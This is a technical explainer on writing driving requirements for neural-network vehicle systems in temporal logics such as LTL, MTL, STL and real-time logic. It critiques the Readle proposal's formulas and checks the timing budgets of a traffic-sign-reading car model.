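# Temporal-logic requirements for neural-network driving systems on in-vehicle computers

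## Background: driving requirements, temporal logic and the computer in the car

Temporal logic is a branch of formal logic for statements about what happens over time, such as that a condition always holds, an event eventually happens, or one state lasts until another begins. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s to specify what programs should do. Engineers now also use it to write driving rules in a form that software can check against a simulated or real drive.

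Driving rules written in English leave out many details that such software needs. "Stop at the stop sign" doesn't specify a distance from the line, a speed that counts as stopped or a minimum wait. Human drivers fill these gaps from habit, and courts settle the rest. For an automated car, someone has to choose the numbers in advance, and the same drive can pass or fail depending on the choice.

### From the sign to the brakes

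*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes the chain of components between the sign and the brakes as a closed loop. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) produce raw data. A perception system, which usually relies on neural networks, turns the data into a list of objects and their positions. A path planner uses that list to choose a course for the next few seconds, and a controller converts the course into steering, accelerator and brake commands. As the car moves, the sensors pick up a new scene and the loop repeats. Some designs replace several of these steps with one "end-to-end" network that converts images directly into commands. In the modular design, if the perception system misses a stop sign, the planner cannot account for it and the car may not stop.

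The loop runs inside the car because sending sensor data to a remote server and waiting for the answer would add to the delay on every pass. At 10 m/s, a car covers a metre every tenth of a second. *READLE* (Hussain, 2022), which proposes a single notation for the car and its network, gives this delay as the reason why a vehicle with hundreds of sensors processes its data locally. Computing close to the source of the data is usually called "edge" computing, and the computer in the vehicle is the edge hardware.

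Edge hardware has fixed limits on power, memory and processing speed. Engineers train the network on large machines elsewhere and load only the trained version into the car, but even that can take up a lot of memory. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by today's standards, has 60 million parameters, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each. Speed is the tighter constraint in many designs. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and a network that needs longer must skip frames or fall behind. Faster computation generally draws more power from the vehicle.

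Requirements are therefore of two kinds. Hussain calls a statement of what the system should do when an event occurs a functional requirement, such as stopping when the car comes up to a red light. Performance requirements set limits on the system's speed, accuracy or energy use, such as "the network detects at least 99% of stop signs" or "the computer draws no more than a given number of watts". Some requirements combine the two. "Stop within 3 seconds of reaching the sign" specifies both an action and a time limit, and most of the formulas that matter for driving have this mixed form.

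### One rule in four logics

A formal version of the stopping rule needs a trigger and a response. The trigger, *arrive*, is the moment when the stop line comes within 15 m of the front bumper, and the response is a standstill.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a drive as a sequence of states, in each of which a proposition such as *stopped* is either true or false. To the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies" it adds operators that range over later states. □p, "always p", holds in a state if p is true there and in every state after it. ◇p, "eventually p", holds if p is true there or in some later state. ○p refers to the next state, and p U q, "p until q", holds if q comes true at some point and p is true all the way up to it. The stopping rule becomes

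$$\Box(\textit{arrive} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{stopped})$$

Temporal logic of this kind deals only with the order of events and states, as the University of Washington course text *4.2 Propositional, Predicate, and Temporal Logics* points out. It does not measure time, so a car that runs the sign at full speed and parks in its garage an hour later satisfies the formula.

"Until" does better with the part of the rule about waiting. The UK Highway Code's Rule 171 tells drivers to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap, and Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, write it in LTL as

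$$\textit{sign} \rightarrow \Box\big(\textit{stop}\ U\ (\textit{gap} \wedge (\textit{gap}\ U\ \textit{enter}))\big)$$

The formula means that if the junction has a stop sign, then it is always the case that the car stops until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters. The line on the road is not represented separately but is absorbed into the proposition *stop*, and Schwammberger and Alves go on to develop a logic of road space because such spatial detail is lost. The formula also has a less obvious defect. Its trigger, the presence of a stop sign, is outside the "always", so, read literally, the obligation to stop and then enter applies again in every later state. A car that passes one sign and drives home therefore violates the formula. Placing the trigger inside the "always", as in the simpler formula above, avoids this.

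LTL remains in use. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that automatically translates Virginia's traffic law into a version of LTL for finite sequences, and reports that it captured the necessary temporal meaning of 83.9% of the sections evaluated. Its formula for the duty to make way for an emergency vehicle requires the car to pull over to the edge of the road, clear of the junction, and stay there until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching. But the formula uses the "eventually" operator for pulling over, so it sets no limit on how long the driver may take.

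Metric temporal logic (MTL) supplies the clock by attaching a time interval to each operator:

$$\Box(\textit{arrive} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\,\textit{stopped})$$

This pattern, called bounded response, requires B to follow within d seconds whenever A happens. If time advances in fixed steps, the interval is shorthand for a longer formula built from "next" operators. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) show that "within 2 to 3 steps" takes five of them in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of methods for checking machines that act in the physical world. Continuous time has no next instant, so there the interval expresses timing requirements that LTL cannot.

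The inability of LTL to express a duration led Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, to use MTL for German traffic law. Their stop-sign rule, drawn from statute, court decisions and the advice of lawyers, looks backwards:

$$\Box\big((\textit{passing line} \wedge \textit{stop sign} \wedge \neg\textit{traffic light}) \rightarrow O(\Box_{[0,3]}(\textit{line in front} \wedge \textit{standstill}))\big)$$

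The operator O means "once", at some past moment. Whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign and no traffic light governs the junction, it must earlier have stood still for 3 seconds with the line in front of it. "Standstill" means a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero, and "line in front" means that the line is less than 1 m away.

Signal temporal logic (STL) brings such numbers out into the formula. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it for quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage or speed. Its basic statements are inequalities over signals, and everything else grows out of a short grammar:

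$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid f(x) \geq 0 \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\, U_I\, \varphi_2$$

Here x is the vector of signals, f is any real-valued function of it, and I is a time interval. The formula φ₁ U_I φ₂ holds at time t if φ₂ holds at some t′ in the interval t + I and φ₁ holds from t to t′. "Eventually" and "always" need no rules of their own: ◇_I φ is short for "true until φ", and □_I φ for "not eventually not φ". *ScenicRules* (2026), a recent benchmark for automated driving, derives both operators in the same way. With d for the distance to the stop line in metres and v for the speed in m/s, the stopping rule reads

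$$\Box\big(\uparrow(d \leq 15) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}(v \leq 0.5)\big)$$

The arrow ↑ marks the instant a condition becomes true. Maler and Ničković add it to STL in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* because the language has no direct way to name an instantaneous event. Without the arrow, the rule would apply at every moment spent within 15 m of the line, and a car that had stopped and waited would break it while moving off.

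Temporal logic does not require the 0.5 m/s threshold. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for end-to-end driving systems, counts a stop signal as violated if the speed stays above 0.1 the whole time the car overlaps the signal's zone of influence. A car that slows to 0.05 m/s for an instant in the zone and then continues complies under this definition but violates Maierhofer and colleagues' three-second rule.

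The stopping position needs as much care as the speed. *Argus* ties the stop to a zone, while the STL formula above also holds for a car that halts well beyond the line. Replacing the response with "v ≤ 0.5 and d ≥ 0" fixes this, but may be too strict. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in which the car stopped at traffic lights 98 times without a collision. Every stop ended between 0.37 and 1.61 m past the line, so all 98 fail with d ≥ 0 in the formula. With an allowance of 1.2 m, the limit of what the assessment treats as normal, 73 pass and 25 fail.

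Real-time logic (RTL) comes from a different tradition. Jahanian and Mok (1986), in *Safety analysis of timing properties in real-time systems*, built it for reasoning about computers that must meet deadlines. It is ordinary first-order logic, with "for all" and "there exists", plus one function: @(E, i) is the time of the i-th occurrence of event E. RTL has no "always" and no "eventually". A quantifier over occurrences does the job of each:

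$$\forall i\, \exists j:\ @(\textit{Arrive}, i) \leq @(\downarrow\!\textit{Brake}, j)\ \wedge\ @(\downarrow\!\textit{Brake}, j) \leq @(\textit{Arrive}, i) + 30$$

In RTL, ↑ marks the start of an action and ↓ marks its end, so ↓Brake is the moment when the car has finished braking to a standstill. Time is counted in whole units, here tenths of a second. For every arrival, there is a completed stop at the same time or at most 3 seconds later.

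The standard deadline pattern in the Washington text requires an action to start after the trigger and end before the deadline. That is right for a computation, but for braking it would fail a careful driver who began to slow down before the trigger, 20 m from the line. The formula also requires only that some j exist, so one stop can satisfy it for two arrivals less than 3 seconds apart. The course text prevents this by requiring the deadline to be no longer than the minimum separation between events.

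RTL suits requirements about events and time limits, such as how soon the network must finish after the sensor fires and how soon the brakes must then engage. Requirements on speeds and distances, which change continuously, are easier to write in STL. Neither logic can replace the other without some extra definitions.

### Robustness: by how much a drive passes or fails

Besides a yes-or-no verdict, STL allows a graded one, called robustness, which distinguishes a car that stops with room to spare from one that barely stops in time. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives the statement x < c a robustness of c − x, which is positive when the statement is true, negative when it is false, and further from zero the further x is from c. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value in the time window, and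 "always" takes the smallest.

The response part of the rule is "speed is at most 0.5 m/s at some time within 3 s". As an example, a recorder samples the speeds of two cars once a second after they arrive.

| Seconds after arrival | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, speed (m/s) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | |
| Car A, 0.5 − speed | −9.5 | −5.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | **+0.5** |
| Car B, speed (m/s) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | |
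| Car B, 0.5 − speed | −9.5 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | **−0.5** |

Car A satisfies the formula with robustness +0.5, and Car B violates it with robustness −0.5. Over a whole drive with many signs, the outer "always" takes the minimum, so the drive's robustness is no higher than that of its worst stop.

Donzé and colleagues prove that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. They also prove that if a signal satisfies the formula with robustness r, any other signal that stays within r of it at every moment also satisfies the formula. Car A therefore still passes if its speedometer error stays below 0.5 m/s.

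Robustness of this kind measures the shortfall in speed and ignores lateness. A car doing 0.6 m/s at the deadline scores −0.1 whether it stops a tenth of a second later or creeps on forever. An earlier paper by Donzé and Maler also defined a version along the time axis. Combining speed with position causes another problem, because "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, one in metres per second and the other in metres. Unless the engineer rescales them, which one is smaller depends on the choice of units.

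### Four uses of a formula

Engineers can use the same formula to prove a property of a model, search for failures in simulation, check recorded drives and monitor a car on the road, but a result of "true" supports a different conclusion in each case.

**Proof on a model.** Here the engineer describes the system mathematically and shows that every possible behaviour of the description satisfies the formula. In model checking, a program does this by exploring all paths through the model. RTL lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose the specification states that the perception system reports the sign within 5 tenths of a second of arrival, and that the car stands still within 20 tenths of the report. Then

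$$@(\downarrow\!\textit{Brake}, i) \leq @(\textit{Report}, i) + 20 \leq @(\textit{Arrive}, i) + 25$$

and the 30-tenth deadline follows. Jahanian and Mok distinguish three outcomes of such an analysis, and this is the good one, in which the safety assertion is a theorem. If braking could take up to 28 tenths, the assertion would fail in some circumstances, namely when a slow report and a slow stop coincide. If braking on this road never took less than 35 tenths, no behaviour of the system could satisfy it.

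The proof covers all behaviours of the model, including those nobody thought to test, but it applies to the car only as far as its premises are true of the car. The hardest premise to establish is the one about a neural network, that the perception system reports the sign within half a second. Exhaustive methods also soon reach their limits. Bartocci and colleagues consider complete formal verification of systems that interact with the physical world "impossible, if not meaningless", because no exact model of that world exists. There has been some progress on verifying the network alone since Tuncali and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exhaustive verification with a network in the loop was in its infancy. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a method that checks approximately whether small changes to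 an input can alter the result of a network combined with logical rules. The exact version of that problem remains NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

**Falsification in simulation.** Tuncali and colleagues look for a run that violates the formula instead of trying to prove it. No algorithm can, in general, prove that robustness stays positive over all runs of such a system, but minimising robustness is an ordinary, if difficult, optimisation task. The search program simulates a scenario, computes the robustness, changes the settings in a direction that might lower it, and repeats until it drops below zero. In one of their examples, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another whose acceleration varies, and the gap must stay positive after 5 time units. One simulated run has a robustness of −1.08, which means the cars collide.

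A run like that shows that the simulated system can violate the requirement, and gives the designers a case to debug. Finding none does not show that the system meets the requirement, since the search may have missed the region where it fails. A counterexample may also reflect the scenario rather than a fault in the car. Given the bare requirement "do not collide", a search that controls the other vehicles will steer them into the car, and no driver could avoid some of those collisions. Tuncali and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the rule to static objects in some scenarios, or adding assumptions about when the car ought to be able to avoid a crash.

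**Evaluation on recorded data.** A checker can evaluate an STL formula on a recording from any source, without a model of the system that produced it. For example, *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) recorded a production Tesla stopping at traffic lights on 25, 35 and 40 mph approaches, and at a stop sign on a 50 mph road. An engineer could run the formula directly on such data. The result describes those drives, and how far it generalises depends on how they came about.

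Maierhofer and colleagues ran their stop-sign rule over recorded traffic at two German intersections. About 90% of the vehicles complied. Most of the others rolled through at low speed, and some stopped on the line or just after it. The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the sign, because most vehicles in the recordings never passed it. A rule of the form "if you pass the sign, then..." is automatically true of a vehicle that does not pass the sign, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If more than half the vehicles satisfied the rule this way, then over a fifth of those that did pass the sign broke it. A compliance rate therefore means little without the number of times the rule's condition was met.

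**Monitoring on the road.** A runtime monitor evaluates the formula while the car drives, so that a person or a supervisory program can step in. It checks a single run and needs no model. The algorithm of Donzé and colleagues computes robustness in time proportional to the length of the signal. A monitor has data only on the drive so far, so a formula about the future may not yet be true or false. Suppose Car B reaches the 15 m mark at time zero and crosses the line about 2.3 seconds later, still doing roughly 3 m/s. The "within 3 s" formula becomes definitely false only at 3 seconds, when the car is 1.5 m past the line.

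Rules about the past, such as Maierhofer and colleagues' "once", are decided at the moment of crossing, which is earlier but still too late to brake. *Argus* evaluates its stop-signal condition over a predicted stretch of the drive, which leaves more time to react but relies on the prediction. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) also uses a past-time logic for systems that contain neural networks, with predicates that stand for events.

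A monitor in the car usually takes its events from the perception system it is supposed to check. In a recording made from outside the car, the stop sign is known to be there. On board, if the network misses the sign and no map supplies it, *arrive* never becomes true, the rule holds vacuously, and the monitor raises no alarm when the car drives through without stopping.

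## Readle: one notation for the car and its network

The formulas so far describe what the car does, but not how accurate the network behind its decisions must be, how much memory it may use, or how long it may train. If different engineers set those limits, one group's choice can make the other's deadline impossible to meet. For example, a larger network may recognise more signs but produce its output too late for the car to brake in time.

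Hussain proposed Readle in 2022 as a way to write both sets of requirements in RTL so that a designer can look at them together. It began as a project for a course on real-time systems at the University of Houston, and Hussain calls the result an "idea/perspective paper". The proposal has no accompanying software tool, experiment or vehicle implementation, so the way to test it is to take its formulas literally and see which drives satisfy them.

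### From a list of resources to one formula

A designer using Readle first lists the resources of the vehicle and the network, such as storage and battery life, then writes requirements for each in ordinary English. The two sets of requirements overlap because the network runs inside the vehicle. The car's storage limits the size of the network, and the time the car can spend off the road limits how long retraining may take. The designer then translates each sentence into RTL, joins all the formulas with AND, and turns the result into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of a true/false formula. Because a car has many functions, Hussain suggests going through the steps once per function and joining the partial results at the end.

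AND is the natural way to combine requirements because a design has to meet all of them. It also lets the designer add a requirement later without rewriting the others.

For a car that comes up to a red light, Hussain gives this formula:

$$\forall x:\ @(\textit{RedLightApproach}, x) \leq @(\uparrow\!\textit{BrakeToStop}, x)$$

The power requirement is that the battery must supply at least P watts for the car to come to a safe stop. RTL has no symbol for watts, so the formula turns the moment when power falls below a threshold into an event, and ties a warning to it:

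$$\forall x:\ @(\textit{PowerBelow}_{P+\text{margin}}, x) \leq @(\uparrow\!\textit{UnsafeToDriveWarning}, x)$$

On the network's side, Hussain assumes that training takes place while the car is out of service and should last no longer than the maximum downtime. With a missing @ restored and a repeated quantifier removed, the printed formula is

$$\forall x:\ @(\downarrow\!\textit{Train}, x) - @(\uparrow\!\textit{Train}, x) \leq @(\downarrow\!\textit{SystemDown}, x) - @(\uparrow\!\textit{SystemDown}, x) + \textit{LoadTime}$$

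Hussain describes the network's other properties in words, without formulas. The only statement about accuracy is that the vehicle can stipulate a level the trained network must reach. Batch size is the number of training examples the network processes at a time. Larger batches speed up training until they fill the training machine's memory, but that machine is normally outside the car, so the limit does not affect the edge hardware. Hussain defines model size as the number of neurons and names the car's storage as the main limit on it. The storage a model needs actually depends on the number of weights (the connection strengths between neurons) and the number of bits each one takes. Storing AlexNet's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 cuts its size from 240 megabytes to 120 without changing the number of neurons.

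A designer could handle accuracy the way Readle handles power, by requiring the event "the network passes a test at 99%" to come before "the car loads the network". RTL can order the two events, but it treats the 99% only as part of a name. The thresholds in the power rule have the same problem. RTL treats "power below 500 W" and "power below 400 W" as unrelated labels, so unless the designer adds a formula that connects them, the specification allows power to drop below 400 W without ever dropping below 500 W.

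### Drives that the formulas accept

Suppose a car approaches a red light at time 200, counted in tenths of a second, and starts to brake at time 800, a minute later. The red-light formula holds because 200 ≤ 800. It requires only that braking not start before the approach, so any delay satisfies it, while a careful driver who starts braking at time 195 violates it. The formula also needs a convention for a car that never brakes, because, as *4.2 Propositional, Predicate, and Temporal Logics* notes, @(E, i) has no value for an occurrence that never happens. If the convention counts "never" as infinitely late, a car that runs the light without braking also satisfies the formula.

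What the formula lacks is an upper bound. The Washington text has one in its first RTL example, a test that must finish within 30 seconds of a button press, and the same pattern with a deadline of d gives

$$\forall x:\ @(\textit{RedLightApproach}, x) \leq @(\uparrow\!\textit{BrakeToStop}, x)\ \wedge\ @(\downarrow\!\textit{BrakeToStop}, x) \leq @(\textit{RedLightApproach}, x) + d$$

The deadline applies to the end of braking, since a car could start in time and still roll gently through the junction.

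There is still a fault in the matching. The same x appears on both sides, so the formula pairs the tenth red light with the tenth braking. If the car stops for a pedestrian at time 50 and then stops properly at its first red light at time 200, the first braking comes before the first red light and the formula is false. Every later red light has the wrong partner as well. The stop-sign rule in the previous section avoids this by asking only that some braking j fit each arrival i:

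$$\forall i\, \exists j:\ @(\textit{RedLightApproach}, i) \leq @(\downarrow\!\textit{BrakeToStop}, j) \leq @(\textit{RedLightApproach}, i) + d$$

This version also accepts the careful driver. But it leaves the car free to stop and then drive on while the light is still red. The event that matters most is crossing the line, and RTL can express that directly. For a given junction, let *Red* be the period for which the light stays red and *Cross* the moment when the car crosses the line:

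$$\forall i, j:\ @(\textit{Cross}, j) < @(\uparrow\!\textit{Red}, i)\ \vee\ @(\downarrow\!\textit{Red}, i) \leq @(\textit{Cross}, j)$$

Every crossing must happen before a red period begins or after it ends. The Washington text uses the same form to require that two computations never overlap.

The low-power rule also lacks an upper bound, so a warning that comes an hour after the drop in power satisfies it. It measures the wrong quantity, too. Power is the rate at which the battery delivers energy, and a stop takes a certain amount of energy over several seconds. If the computer and the brake system together draw 500 W and a stop takes 5 seconds, the car needs 2,500 joules. A nearly empty battery might still deliver 500 W with only 1,000 joules left, and the car would go dark after 2 seconds. The rule should therefore respond to the energy remaining as well as to the power available:

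$$\forall i\, \exists j:\ @(\textit{EnergyBelow}, i) \leq @(\uparrow\!\textit{Warning}, j) \leq @(\textit{EnergyBelow}, i) + d$$

Here the threshold is the energy for one stop plus whatever the car uses up before it acts on the warning.

In the training rule, the loading time is on the wrong side. If the car is off the road for 8 hours and loading takes half an hour, the formula permits 8.5 hours of training, and the car returns an hour late. Training and loading have to fit inside the downtime together, and the clearest way to write this is to fix where each begins and ends:

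$$\forall x:\ @(\uparrow\!\textit{SystemDown}, x) \leq @(\uparrow\!\textit{Train}, x)\ \wedge\ @(\downarrow\!\textit{Train}, x) + \textit{LoadTime} \leq @(\downarrow\!\textit{SystemDown}, x)$$

The new version also excludes a case that the printed rule allows, where a training run of acceptable length starts after the car is back on the road. But the car may not need to wait for the training. Training happens on outside machines, so the car could keep driving with its old network and stop only to load the new one.

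### The decision diagram

A decision diagram works on variables that are true or false. Hussain does not explain exactly how an inequality between times becomes such a variable, but the plainest reading is that each inequality gets its own.

To see what the diagram does, take a car that should brake if its camera reports a red light (c) or a radio message from the light reports one (m), provided that the brakes are ready (b). The formula is (c ∨ m) ∧ b. A full decision tree for it tests c, then m, then b, and has 7 tests and 8 outcomes. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, shrinks a tree for a function of this form by three rules. Merge all outcomes that have the same value. Merge any tests of the same variable whose branches lead to the same places. Drop any test whose two branches both lead to one place. Three tests remain:

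| Test | If false | If true |
|---|---|---|
| c: camera reports red | go to m | go to b |
| m: radio reports red | result 0 | go to b |
| b: brakes ready | result 0 | result 1 |

Lee drew similar diagrams in 1959, as did Akers in 1978. In *Graph-based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), Bryant restricted the order in which the tests may appear. With the order fixed, each formula has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Two formulas are therefore equivalent exactly when their reduced diagrams are identical, and a formula cannot be satisfied exactly when its diagram reduces to the single result 0.

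The order in which a diagram tests its variables can greatly affect its size. Bryant gives the example of a formula over n pairs of variables that is true if both variables in at least one pair are true. A diagram that tests each variable next to its partner needs 2n tests, while one that tests the first variable of every pair before any of the second needs 2(2ⁿ − 1). For ten pairs, that is 20 tests against 2,046. Hussain's sample formula, (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s), has two pairs and needs 4 tests in the first order and 6 in the second.

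Requirements joined by AND are about the easiest case. If each requirement is one variable, the diagram is a chain that tests them in turn and ends at 0 as soon as one fails, so it contains no more information than the designer's original list. A diagram is more useful when the formulas contain "or", as the rule about crossing the line does, or share conditions.

### Two deadlines that clash

Suppose the vehicle's engineers require braking to start at most 3 tenths of a second after the camera takes a picture. The network's engineers, meanwhile, have chosen a network that needs at least 5 tenths to process the picture before the car can respond. With F for the time of the picture and B for the start of braking, the two statements are

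$$p:\ B \leq F + 3 \qquad\qquad q:\ B \geq F + 5$$

The diagram for p ∧ q has two tests and a path to 1 on which p and q are both true, so a program that reads the diagram will report that the requirements are satisfiable. But no value of B meets both requirements, because together they imply 5 ≤ 3. The diagram does not show this conflict between the car's deadline and the network's running time, which a shared notation should reveal.

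*Deciding Separation Formulas with SAT* (Strichman, Seshia and Bryant, 2002) explains this kind of error. Replacing inequalities with Boolean variables discards transitivity, the rule that x ≥ y and y ≥ z together imply x ≥ z. The remedy is to find the impossible combinations of truth values and add constraints to the formula that exclude them. In the example, the added constraint is ¬(p ∧ q), which correctly reduces the diagram to 0.

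A constraint graph reveals impossible combinations of inequalities. Each event is a node, and each inequality, rewritten as x − y ≤ k, is an arrow from y to x with weight k. The deadline B − F ≤ 3 gives an arrow from F to B with weight 3, and the network's running time, F − B ≤ −5, gives an arrow back with weight −5. The weights around this loop total −2, and adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false. Any loop with a negative total leads to a contradiction in the same way. Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell (2016), in *Satisfiability Modulo Difference Logic*, also state that if there is no such loop, the inequalities are compatible, and the shortest paths through the graph give a timetable that meets them all.

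A conflict is harder to spot by eye when the loop passes through several events. Suppose the network takes at least 2 tenths of a second to produce a result and the brake electronics take at least 2 tenths more, again with 3 tenths allowed from picture to braking. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together make a loop with a total of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. If the engineers relax the deadline to 5 tenths, the total becomes +1, and the shortest paths give a workable timetable, with the picture at 0, the result at 2 and braking at 4. Bellman-Ford, the standard algorithm for this check, takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of arrows. When it finds a negative loop, the arrows in the loop show the engineers which requirements clash and so which ones to renegotiate.

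A graph alone handles only inequalities joined by "and". When the formula also contains "or", a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can combine a search over true/false choices with the arithmetic check. The closest replacement for Readle's final step is a difference decision diagram, which Strichman and colleagues describe among the alternatives to their method. Its nodes contain inequalities instead of plain variables, and a program runs Bellman-Ford along each path to check whether the inequalities on it can all hold.

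The repair can be slow because a graph can contain exponentially many loops. In the experiments of Strichman and colleagues, generating the formula took longer than solving it. Bryant and Velev (2000) point out that, for the similar case of equalities between quantities, finding an assignment that respects transitivity is NP-hard even with the decision diagram already built, whereas checking satisfiability from the diagram is trivial without the transitivity condition.

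### What a program can decide about RTL

The graph method is nearly as old as RTL. A year after Jahanian and Mok published the logic in 1986, Jahanian and Mok (1987), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach for Timing Analysis and its Implementation*, gave a procedure for a subset of its formulas. It builds a graph from the system's specification and the negation of the safety assertion, then looks for contradictory loops. (Theirs have positive totals; the sign depends on which way round one writes the inequalities.)

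The negation is important, and Readle has no counterpart to it. Joining all the requirements with AND can show only that they don't contradict each other. In the earlier stop-sign example with a 30-tenth deadline, if stopping can take up to 28 tenths after the report, the car sometimes stops too late. The requirements are still satisfiable together, because the car may happen to stop quickly. To show that the car always meets the deadline, one has to join the specification to the statement that the car misses it, and find that combination impossible. The combination is impossible if stopping takes at most 20 tenths, but possible if it can take 28.

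No program can carry out this analysis for every RTL formula, because RTL is undecidable. Alur and Henzinger (1990) proved in *Real-Time Logics* that no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether some timeline satisfies it, even if the only arithmetic allowed on times is adding one. The difficulty comes from the @ function, which gives every type of event its own sequence of times. With two sequences that advance independently, one can write a formula whose solutions correspond to the endless runs of a simple computer with two counters. An algorithm that decided RTL could then answer questions about such computers that no algorithm can answer. Alur and Henzinger give a decision procedure for MTL over whole units of time, though its running time is doubly exponential.

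Other researchers looked for parts of RTL that a program could handle. Millet (1991), in *Multicycles and RTL logic satisfiability*, classed the Jahanian-Mok method as a semidecision procedure, which may not finish on every input, and extended it with a way to represent infinitely many loops at once. Andrei and Cheng (2007), in *Verifying Linear Real-Time Logic Specifications*, replaced the graph with matrices because a graph can relate only two events at a time. Readle's printed training rule has four events in one inequality, so it would need this extension, but the corrected rule needs only pairs of events. Cheng later supervised the Houston project that became Readle.

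Path RTL, the fragment behind the graph method, is also undecidable in the form that Jahanian and Mok used, although Andrei and Cheng count it among the decidable fragments. A search for contradictory loops can miss some contradictions, and is fully reliable only for a narrower class of formulas.

Undecidability is not an obstacle for a single drive of limited length, because the formula is finite and an SMT solver can work on it. If the drive has 40 red lights and 60 brakings, "for every red light there is a braking" becomes 40 statements, each a choice among 60 brakings, or 2,400 pairs in total. If the formula also included the 3-tenths deadline and the 5-tenths network, the solver would reject the combination and return the two conflicting inequalities.

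## A sign-reading car with deadlines and an energy budget

A design model can show whether the parts of a car are fast enough together, which Readle's decision diagram cannot. The engineer describes what each component receives, what it sends on and how long it takes, and a program checks whether the whole chain meets its requirements before anyone builds the car. In 2018 Eun-Young Kang and Li Huang, with colleagues at the University of Namur and Sun Yat-sen University, published several such models of a car that reads traffic signs and obeys them.

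They used EAST-ADL, a language that describes a vehicle's electronics as function blocks that pass data to one another. Each requirement applies to one block or to a path through several. *Formal Specification & Analysis of Autonomous Systems in PrCCSL/Simulink Design Verifier* (Kang and Huang, 2018) gives the most detailed list, with 31 timing requirements on a chain of four blocks. A camera takes a picture, a recognition block identifies the sign in it, a controller decides how to change speed or direction, and a vehicle block carries out the decision and updates the speed.

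### Adding up the stages

The camera takes a picture every 50 ms and recognition runs every 200 ms, so recognition uses every fourth picture. Each block has a shortest and a longest permitted running time.

| Stage | Time for the stage (ms) | Total since the picture (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| Sign recognition | 100–150 | 120–180 |
| Controller | 100–150 | 220–330 |
| Vehicle | 50–100 | 270–430 |

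The 270–430 ms in the last row is also the required range for the path from the camera to the change of speed. Kang and Huang set limits on two shorter paths, 120–180 ms for camera and recognition and 150–250 ms for controller and vehicle, and both match the sums. If an engineer swaps in a recognition network that needs up to 250 ms, the whole chain may take up to 530 ms, and the network cannot always finish before its next picture is due.

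The 430 ms starts when the camera takes a picture, which may be some time after the sign comes into view. If the sign appears just after a picture that recognition will use, the car has to wait 200 ms for the next such picture. The worst case is then 630 ms, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 6.3 m.

The four stages rarely all take their longest time at once. Kang, Mu and Huang (2018), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, simulated the same car and recorded the longest delay in each run. Averaged over 500 runs, the longest delay was 146.7 ms for the controller and 96.6 ms for the vehicle block, which add up to 243.3 ms. The longest delay for the two blocks in sequence averaged 229.7 ms. Adding up the maxima therefore gives a safe but somewhat pessimistic limit.

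### When does the car start to brake?

Two of the requirements concern stop signs. The car must stop completely within 3,000 ms of recognising the sign, and it must start braking within a shorter time. Kang and Huang give three values for the shorter limit: 200 ms in the sentence stating the rule, 20 ms in the explanation that follows, and 500 ms in the formula they verify. The neighbouring rules for left and right turns also use 500 ms, so that figure may be a copying error. The limit on how far apart the vehicle block's inputs may arrive is also inconsistent, at 30 ms in the prose and 40 ms in the formula.

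The choice matters because the controller and the vehicle block together take 150–250 ms. Whether the car meets its deadline also depends on which event counts as "start to brake", which the requirement doesn't specify. It could be when the controller sends the brake request, 100–150 ms after it is notified of the sign, or when the vehicle block updates the speed.

| Deadline | Controller sends the brake request (100–150 ms) | Vehicle updates its speed (150–250 ms) |
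|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | never met | never met |
| 200 ms | always met | sometimes missed |
| 500 ms | always met | always met |

If each block's running time were spread evenly over its range, the total would exceed 200 ms half of the time. Kang and colleagues set the requirement at 200 ms throughout their paper. In their simulations, the longest delay in a run averaged 229.7 ms, yet they found the braking rule satisfied. Both results can be right only if "start to brake" refers to something that happens before the car's speed changes, or if the model used a looser limit than the paper states.

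To meet a 200 ms deadline at the wheels, the designer has to shorten the stages, for example to at most 120 ms for the controller and 80 ms for the vehicle. The 2019 follow-up, *Formal Verification of Dynamic and Stochastic Behaviors for Automotive Systems*, requires the speed to change within 50–150 ms of recognition. That would fit within a 200 ms deadline under either reading.

The 3,000 ms rule implies a maximum speed. If braking begins 250 ms after recognition, 2.75 seconds remain. Braking at 8 m/s², the rate the group uses in another of its models, the car can lose 22 m/s in that time, or about 79 km/h, so no controller can make a faster car meet the rule.

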